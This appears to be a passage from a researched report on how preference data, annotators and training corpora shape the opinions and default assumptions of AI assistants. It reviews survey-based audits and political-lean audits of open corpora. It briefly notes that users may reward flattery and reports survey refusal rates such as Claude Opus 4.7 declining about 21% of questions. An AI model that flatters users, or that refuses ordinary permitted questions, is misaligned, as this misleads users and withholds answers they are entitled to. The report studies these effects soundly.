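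The last two columns matter because pooling choices can hide whether people disagree and why. If ten people judge the same prompt and split seven to three, the data shows that they disagree, but not whether the three hold a settled view or chose carelessly. Finding out requires several choices by the same person. Anthropic's released data doesn't show whether people disagreed on a prompt or how one person chose across prompts. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous profile, but only one person rated each prompt. Community Alignment has annotator identifiers and, for some prompts, judgments from several people.

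Balancing a sample on some characteristics does not necessarily balance it on others. Community Alignment balances its subset on age, gender and ethnicity, and Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative. Kirk and colleagues say that the PRISM sample still leans towards people who are white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. A sample can match a census on age and gender and still contain too few religious people, or too few who would confide in a chatbot. PRISM and Community Alignment set a standard for documentation, but they are research datasets and contain no information about who trained the assistants most people use.

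### How developers collect feedback now

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes how the preference data business works as of 2026. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. The developer and the vendor agree on long, detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers the judgments in weekly batches. The early weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of those batches for poor quality. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

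Specialists bring knowledge that the InstructGPT annotators often lacked. OpenAI generally told those annotators to skip evaluations that needed expertise they didn't have. A doctor can spot a dangerous answer that reads well. But doctors also have professional habits, such as how much detail they give a patient and when they recommend an appointment, and a model trained on their choices may learn those habits too. It is less clear what counts as expertise in answering a message about grief, since a bereavement counsellor, a priest and a good friend might each write a different reply.

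When users give feedback, the person who made the request judges the reply. Lambert shows ChatGPT offering a user two replies to choose between, and other assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists feedback that users send through such buttons, along with other data they have chosen to share. A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" knows whether they wanted a reply that mentions faith, while an annotator can only guess. But only some users press the buttons, and they may differ from those who don't. Users may also reward flattery. Lambert raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Having someone else judge them might make models less sycophantic, but that person would again have to guess what the user wanted. Whether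 companies train on user feedback or use it only to compare models depends on the product.

When AI judges replace human annotators, their decisions depend on who writes the principles and on what the judging model has already learned. If a judge has learned to assume that users are secular, it will prefer the secular condolence when it applies the rule about plausible interpretations in Anthropic's constitution. The assistant it trains will then inherit that assumption, even though no person endorsed it. Lambert says that teams new to RLHF often use AI feedback because human data is expensive and difficult to collect, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

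Personal taste has the least influence on rewards that a program can check. In mathematics, the preferred answer can be the correct one. Lambert's other example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters, but it will pass both cheerful and gloomy poems, so the tone has to come from another stage of training. Somebody also still chooses which tasks to check, which shapes the prompt mix.

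Outsiders cannot find out how these sources combine in any leading assistant. According to Lambert, collecting human preferences is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and no openly released model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy.

Official documents describe training data only in broad categories. In a summary prepared under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI describes the training text of GPT-6 Astra as more than 10 trillion tokens of public, partnership, synthetic and human-generated material. "Human-generated" could include both contractors' example answers and users' chats. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The section on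 crowd workers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a report on the new model's testing and safety) is less than a page long.

The leading developers do not publish how many people rated their models' answers, where those people live, what instructions they followed, how often they disagreed, or what share of the prompts concerned each subject. OpenAI published at least partial information on each of these points for InstructGPT. Without the same information about a current assistant, anyone who wants to explain why it gives secular condolences has to rely on experiments with other models.

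### Training prompts and real requests

More is known about what people ask. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort a large sample of consumer conversations. Nearly 80% of the conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The share of use unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. In a second classification, summarised in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to do something, and 11% did neither, usually because the user was reflecting or playing.

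By contrast, annotators classified 46% of the InstructGPT prompts used for the reward model as generation, which means producing a new piece of text such as a story. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were brainstorming and 8% were chat. These categories don't match those in the ChatGPT study, but requests for advice allow a rough comparison. Annotators marked 3.9% of InstructGPT's test prompts as asking for advice and 0.8% as asking for a moral judgment. According to a United Nations University summary of the ChatGPT study, practical guidance makes up around 29% of use. About 10 points of that is tutoring, which annotators might not have called advice, so 19% is a fairer figure. Differences in definition probably explain some of the remaining gap too. Still, advice on what to eat or whether to leave a job depends heavily on what the person wants, and the InstructGPT annotators seem to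 have seen few requests for it.

The difference in language is easier to measure. OpenAI's software classified about 96% of the InstructGPT data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or more. The model often replied in English even when instructions came in other languages. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The InstructGPT figure counts prompts and the ChatGPT figure counts people, but adjusting for that would not bring them close.

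The InstructGPT mix matched the requests of OpenAI's customers at the time better than the academic datasets then available, and annotators preferred the resulting model to versions of GPT-3 trained on those datasets. But use has since changed, and a fixed set of prompts can't reflect that change. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Creating, analysing or finding images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide, and for more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. IANS's *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding, data analysis* reports from OpenAI's figures that users in India ask nearly three times as many coding questions as the global median and about twice as many about education.

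Such averages depend on whose conversations the researchers can see. OpenAI's figures leave out company accounts, and the method in OpenAI (2026) also excludes people who say they are under 18 or who have opted out of having their data used for training. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with about 35% in the OpenAI figures that IANS reports, and neither number describes Indians in general. The donors came from a site for paid online tasks, and many were students, which probably explains much of the difference between the two numbers.

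The donated histories are most useful for showing differences within OpenAI's broad topics. "Practical guidance", for example, covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore also grouped the conversations by similarity, without fixing the topics beforehand. Health was the largest group in India and Brazil, at 8% and 9% of conversations, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan, at 7%. Current affairs was the second-largest group in Nigeria. Religion was a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. A developer could match the worldwide share of "practical guidance" exactly and still train on almost no questions about religious practice.

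Outsiders can check the prompts only when a developer names their source, as the Olmo team did with WildChat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that WildChat's users chose to chat through an unusual interface and tend to be technical.

People also seem to tell ChatGPT more about themselves as they get used to it. Among 449 of the donors, the share of conversations that mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. In India, 69% of these conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which the user set a task. The gap arose mostly because the two kinds of conversation cover different topics. A training set that is nearly all English would therefore underrepresent the conversations in which Indian users say most about their lives.

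One of the researchers read 400 expressive conversations in full and found that nearly all included a request, which usually made sense only given what the person had disclosed. A Brazilian user pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and an illness that made it hard to fulfil, so the question was no longer about the verse. The InstructGPT annotators rarely had this much context. Half of the reward model's training prompts were 64 tokens or shorter, and the annotators could not see the setting in which a customer would use the reply.

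## Surveys of whose opinions models express

When a developer has not published who shaped a model, researchers can try to infer this from the model's answers to survey questions. Polling organisations have already asked large samples of people about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers ask the model the same questions and see whose answers it matches.

### Scoring a model against the public

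Santurkar and colleagues established the usual method in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They compared answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people with incomes under $30,000.

The model receives a question with lettered options. The researchers record the probability of each letter being the model's next token, leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. If a model gives A 60% and B 40%, they treat the model like a population in which 60% of people chose A.

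They then measure W, the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and a group's. W is the least total movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an answer two options counts twice as much as moving it one.

score = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the greatest possible distance and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

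Suppose a question asks how much people trust scientists. A group answers 40% "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "none", while a model puts all its probability on "a great deal". To match the group, 30% of the probability has to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so W is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. With four options, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that gave every option 25% would score higher, at 0.83, although it favours no answer. If nearly everyone in the group answered "a great deal", the first model would score higher.

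| Model's answers | Divided group (40/30/20/10) | United group (70/20/5/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% "a great deal" | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 25% on each option | 0.83 | 0.65 |

"A great deal" is the most common answer in both groups. The score therefore depends on how divided a group is as well as on what most of its members think.

### Base models and feedback-trained models

The base models in OpinionQA expressed opinions closest to those of political moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models expressed opinions closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

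| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The order of the groups changes between davinci and text-davinci-003, but text-davinci-003 also matches every group in the table worse, and the match fell least for liberals. The gaps between groups are small. The 0.016 difference between the richest and poorest equals about a twentieth of a step on a four-option question. The two models were also separate releases and may have differed in more than feedback. AI21's feedback-trained model ranked the groups much as the base models did, so this kind of training does not always produce the shift.

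One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it assigned over 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, but no real group of liberals is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's answers so that the most common one had nearly all the responses, the model's answers came close to those of liberals and moderates. In theory, optimising against pooled judgments can produce this kind of concentration, but a survey of the finished model cannot show that it did so here.

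Every model poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Prompting the models to answer as members of a group helped only modestly. The researchers tried this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, keeping the best of three prompt styles for each question. Most models moved closer to the opinions of most groups, but by similar amounts, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched less well than the others.

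A model's overall lean also did not reliably predict its answers on particular topics. Although text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 generally leaned liberal, they matched conservatives best on religion. A prediction of how these models would reply to the grieving user could easily have been wrong if it was based on their overall lean.

The groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's feedback-trained models resemble the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young graduates. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their results as the annotators' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed who supplied the feedback for its commercial models. The annotators also cannot fully explain why the models match older people's opinions poorly, since the base models did too, without any such feedback.

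### Do the scores measure opinions?

Some of these patterns may come from the test format. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. All the models had a bias related to the option labelled A, whichever answer it stood for. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found that option order strongly affected answers, more so in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one.

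To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. For instance, the models were about as likely to answer yes as no when asked whether they had given birth in the past 12 months, while nearly everyone in the census answers no. Feedback-trained models' answers varied more, but even those of GPT-4, the closest to the census, were nearer to the census answers than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

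As the trust example shows, evenly spread answers score best against whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics were the most evenly divided groups in their categories, and these were the groups base models seemed to represent. People over 65 and widowed people were the least evenly divided in theirs, and all the models seemed to represent them badly. A model that had learned nothing about any of these people could therefore produce both findings.

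This explanation works less well for text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from evenly spread across the options. A model that always chose option A would also give uneven answers, but Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and found that their results held. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still think that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could be an artefact. Their main test used questions that also ask about facts such as sex and income, which a language model doesn't have. But in the opinion surveys they found the same link between a group's score and how divided the group is, so the evidence that base models represent poorer Americans is weak.

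The same doubt applies to the first broad survey of reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into shares with the exponential formula that underlies Bradley–Terry. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same demographic groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between their orderings of the groups. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high.

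The reward models tested here do not show the liberal, educated lean of assistants, though one would expect them to if reward models had caused it. But OpenAI used different reward models. The groups that the tested models matched also include one that an even spread of answers would favour, and small differences in reward between short survey answers would produce such a spread. Describing a group in the prompt had little effect, and the models matched most groups better without the description. Yang gathered most of the data between July and September 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

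### Comparisons between countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one of Anthropic's models, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

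The model often favored one answer much more strongly than people in any country did. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model was closer to Americans than to Russians on this question, but it still represented American opinion poorly.

When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a named country would answer, the model's answers shifted towards those of people in that country and sometimes far overshot them. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, the same share as among Americans. The probability the model gave that answer rose from under 1% by default to 74% when the prompt mentioned Russia, and the model justified the answer with generalisations about traditional Russian families. Translating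 the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

Most of this model's pretraining text was in English, and most of its human feedback came from North Americans. Its training also included written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these evidently did not remove the lean. The researchers expected the amount of feedback training to affect whose opinions the model matched, but they found no strong effect.

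Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, had better evidence on this point because they tested models before and after training. They tested four open chat assistants, their base models and most of the intermediate versions. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three of the other countries. A negative number means it was closer to the other country.

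| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other assistants shifted in a similar way. Their similarity to Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little relative to their similarity to the United States. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 between SFT and preference optimisation, so its shift could have come from either stage.

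Only Llama 2's preference data came from people. The developers of the other three assistants used GPT-4's judgments, so a model can shift towards American opinion without an American rater choosing any of its answers. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences it learned from its own raters. The result also fits the finding about Anthropic's model if most of the shift happens early and further feedback adds little.

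Ryan and colleagues then tested whether an assistant picks up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model for an assistant called Starling score answers that named different countries. The reward model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with American adults' favourability ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling's own ranking had little in common with the reward model's and was similar to those of other models built on the same base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the base model's preferences survived because questions like these rarely came up in preference training. The same could happen with condolences if few of the training prompts involve them.

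### Models released in 2026

In the most detailed recent survey, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 30 countries who had answered the European Social Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times in English, took its most frequent answer, and measured that answer's distance from each person's.

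The models' answers were again closer to those of people with more education and higher incomes, less religious people, and people in richer western countries. Sweden had the best match and Bulgaria the worst, 0.09 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who were struggling most. These differences are consistent but small, since 0.05 is a quarter of a step on a question with five options.

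The broad pattern has therefore lasted for three years and appears in models from American, European and Chinese companies. However, older people, who used to match every model badly, now match some relatively well. The new survey also breaks the lean down further than earlier ones could. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the differences between countries barely changed, so Sweden's good match is not simply due to its having more graduates. Even country and 15 personal characteristics together explained only 28% to 43% of the variation between individuals, depending on the model, so describing a model's opinions as those of a Swedish professional would leave out most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's.

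The overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents people better. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues checked whether a group's tendency to give extreme answers could explain their results, and concluded that it may contribute for these two models but does not account for the main pattern.

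Refusals create another gap. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer about 21% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 5%. To compare all ten models on the same set, the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the models would assume about users on those subjects.

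### Multiple choice and free answers

People seldom ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters with the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements with no neutral option. When they gave ten models the options without requiring a choice, neither version of GPT-4 chose one for any statement. In a sample of replies from all ten models that chose no option, 63% gave arguments for both sides, so forcing a choice removes the response a user would most likely have seen.

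Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten phrasings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small model from Mistral did so on 14. The researchers then asked both models to take a clear position in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral's model on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format made them more likely to agree.

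Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about how a model behaves in a particular setting rather than about its values in general. Their results are still consistent with a weaker general claim, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every phrasing of the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites work by David Rozado in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different tests. The direction of a lean seems more reliable than its size, and a single answer is less reliable than either.

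The collapse onto one answer also appears in free text. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three open base models and the assistant made from each. Two of the three pairs are from the Olmo 3 family. The researchers interviewed the models using 59 Pew questions about the economy, without showing the answer options, and used another language model to sort the replies into Pew's categories. Without lettered options, a preference for the letter A could not affect the replies.

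For the larger Olmo pair, about 27% of the base model's answers would have had to change category to match the human distribution, compared with 43% of the assistant's. The assistants' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' were, even though the researchers had raised the randomness setting to encourage variety. When told to answer as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants, the assistants made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are, while the base models made them about 30% too small.

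These results only partly resolve the doubts about the base models. An even spread over the four options would also have had about 27% of its answers in the wrong category. But the base models did better than an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons that took the order of the options into account, so they had learned something about which answers are common. The assistants' narrowness is harder to attribute to the survey format.

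### Everyday requests in five countries

Zhang and colleagues asked people what they want from an assistant instead of what they believe, which is closer to ordinary use. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. The researchers wrote 60 prompts of the kind people send to chatbots, including requests for writing help and travel recommendations, and showed each person 20 of them. For each prompt, participants chose the answer they preferred from four written in their own language.

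About 70% of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Each prompt had four answers. The researchers prepared one for each end of a dimension and a balanced one in between, and the fourth was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

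A traditional or survival choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, excluding any choice of the Llama answer. In all five countries, the average score was near the middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was closer to one end of the dimension than the balanced answer was. It had agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every score for every model fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably widen the range of values they expressed, and this narrow range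 limits what developers can learn from preference data built from such replies.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models gave. The 41% figure does not mean that people would like 41% of the models' answers. It can also overstate the match, because it counts even the most secular person as matched, however much more moderate the models might be.

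Some of the variation among people is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would have an expected average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 over seven prompts. A few people with no real preference would therefore look quite traditional or quite secular. This noise affects the exact percentage, but it cannot explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

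In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned in the same direction as in English but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. So an assistant may treat Hindi as a hint about what the user wants, although translating survey questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish had not brought Anthropic's model closer to the opinions of people who speak those languages. The hint is missing when an Indian user writes in English, as the Indians who donated their ChatGPT histories usually did, even when discussing their feelings.

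### Opinions and assumptions about the user

A model's answers to survey questions can differ from its default assumptions about what other people want. For example, a model might answer that God is not important in its life, which may be the only sensible answer for software, and still offer a prayer to a bereaved user. Another might refuse to discuss religion in a survey but write every condolence in secular terms.

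Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) show in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* that the difference matters in practice. They gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. One version of the prompt mentioned the user's country, another told the model to answer as though it came from that country, and a third asked it to predict how a person from there would answer. They measured how far each version moved the model's answers from its English default towards those of real people in that country.

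For GPT-5.4, mentioning the user's country closed about 2% of the gap, role-play closed 9%, and prediction closed 21%. No method could close the whole gap, because a single answer can't perfectly match a country whose people disagree. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three versions closed about 6%. Changing only the language altered all four models' answers, but it moved three models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak that language.

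GPT-5.4 could therefore predict a country's opinions better than its own answers suggested, but it made little use of that ability when it learned where the user came from. So the distance between a model's survey answers and Egyptian opinion reveals little about how well the model would guess what an Egyptian user wants. Making little use of the ability isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who asks a model what it thinks may not want it to guess their opinion from their nationality and repeat it back. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much a model's answers should change.

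Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked models to estimate the percentage of people who gave each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 misplaced about 14% of responses, roughly half the error of assuming an even spread across the answers. The larger Olmo assistant misplaced 19% when it estimated the percentages and 43% when it answered as the people themselves. A model can give a narrow range of answers and still estimate fairly accurately how much people disagree.

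Of these surveys, the five-country study offers the best evidence about which preferences models assume by default, because its models answered ordinary requests and its participants judged which replies they would like to receive. But researchers wrote the prompts, and the participants didn't need the replies themselves, so someone who prefers a spiritual answer in a survey might want something different on the day of a funeral.

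### Why a match does not identify a cause

The group whose opinions best match a model's may not be the source of those opinions, even when its members resemble the people who wrote the training text or rated the answers. In the European results, people who spend the most time online matched the models relatively well, as one would expect if they had written much of the training text. But people who spend the least time online also matched relatively well, and they presumably wrote very little of it.

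Demographic characteristics are also correlated. In many places, graduates are richer and less religious than other people, so a model that had picked up only secular attitudes would also look closer to graduates and to the rich. The choice of questions can also affect which groups a model appears to resemble. Several questions in the European survey concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that disagreement on these subjects may partly explain the lower scores among religious people.

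A developer could produce that support for equal rights with a written rule, even if no annotator or author shared the views of the group the model ends up matching. The same answers could also come from pretraining text that mostly favours equality, example answers by another company's model, or raters who reward tolerance. In each case, the survey would find that the model agrees with Swedes more than with Bulgarians.

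## What audits of the training text find

An audit examines the training text itself, whereas a survey examines only the finished model and so cannot show where its opinions came from. Outsiders can audit the text only if the developer has released it, which rules out the leading commercial assistants.

An auditor can ask who wrote the text, whom it is about, or what values it expresses. If a British reporter writes about a funeral in Lagos and treats the prayers as a local curiosity, an auditor counting authors would list the article under Britain, and one counting places would list it under Nigeria. Neither count would show what a model might learn from it about comforting a mourner.

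### How an audit works

Pretraining corpora are too large to read in full, so auditors sample them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) sampled the training data of Olmo 3 and two other open models, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models learn. All three models were trained mostly on English text, and they share no corpora.

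The sampling algorithm goes through a corpus once. It keeps the first N documents, then each later document, the kth in the corpus, has an N/k chance of replacing a randomly chosen one of those kept. This makes every document equally likely to be in the sample. Ceron and colleagues left out code and mathematics, drew 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and about 200,000 from most of the others, and discarded any that were not in English.

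That left 1.4 million documents, too many for people to classify, so two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as political if either model labelled it left-leaning or right-leaning. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label applied. The neutral label covered documents with no political content as well as those with no clear lean.

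The researchers then checked these labels against human labels. On news articles that human annotators had labelled, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 web documents, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Missing more of the left-leaning documents would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is.

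Mislabelling neutral documents could have the opposite effect, but the web check did not test for this because it included only documents that people had labelled left or right. The classifier labelled about 94% of the documents in Olmo 3's main corpus neutral. If it mislabelled one neutral document in 100 as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. It gave 14% of the neutral news articles a political label, although news is presumably harder to classify than neutral web pages such as recipes.

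To compare text with model answers, an auditor needs to put both on the same scale. Ceron and colleagues used eight broad policies, such as expanded social welfare and restrictive migration. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones,

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the sample from Pythia's corpus, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.54. The models answered 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. The researchers varied the wording of the statements and instructions so that no single wording would decide the result. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement and scored them from −1 to 1.

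### Political text in the corpora of three open models

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | later pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | SFT of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
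| Dolci DPO | preference optimisation of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. Political text is about half as common in the fine-tuning data as in the pretraining corpora, but it leans further left. From Dolma 3 to the SFT data, the share of left-leaning documents falls by about 40% and the share of right-leaning documents by more than 80%.

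One reason may be that the SFT data includes example answers that decline to insult or generalise about a group. Two topics with keywords such as "harmful", "respect" and "stereotypes" rank among the 20 most frequent in its political documents, but not in Dolma 3's, and they probably come from such answers. A developer might include these answers only to make the assistant polite, but a classifier that checks for "social justice" could label many of them left-leaning.

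Even an accurate count of left-leaning answers in the preference data would not show which way training pushes the model, because a pair in which both answers lean left adds to the count but does little to push the model left.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the pretraining corpora by matching web addresses to 94 popular US news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the matched documents came from outlets they classed as left-leaning. This adds less support than it seems to, because they classed 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) as left-leaning, so equal contributions from every outlet would have given almost the same result. The check also covered only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

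Political lean is also a poor guide to what a corpus contains about grief or faith. In Dolma 3, Christianity was among the 20 most frequent topics of right-leaning documents but not of left-leaning ones, while in the SFT data it was frequent on both sides. Most condolences are presumably among the neutral documents, which the researchers sorted only by subject. In a pooled sample of 30,000 neutral documents, 964 belonged to a group labelled "Mental Health Support". That label doesn't show whether the advice was secular or religious, which matters more for the grieving message than political lean does.

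### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation between the model's stances and the text's was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. But five of the pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, and of the other two, only Falcon 2 had a statistically significant correlation, also 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's result to its many invalid answers, which is plausible because it is a base model that follows instructions poorly.

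Each correlation is based on eight policies, four left-wing and four right-wing. If the text and the model both lean left, both will have mostly positive scores on the left-wing policies and negative scores on the right-wing ones, which is almost enough to produce a high correlation. The invented scores below show that the correlation can be high even when little else matches.

| | Left-wing policies | Right-wing policies |
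|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 |
| Model | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 |

The correlation is 0.88 even though the order within each group is exactly reversed. For example, the model most strongly supports the left-wing policy that the text supports least.

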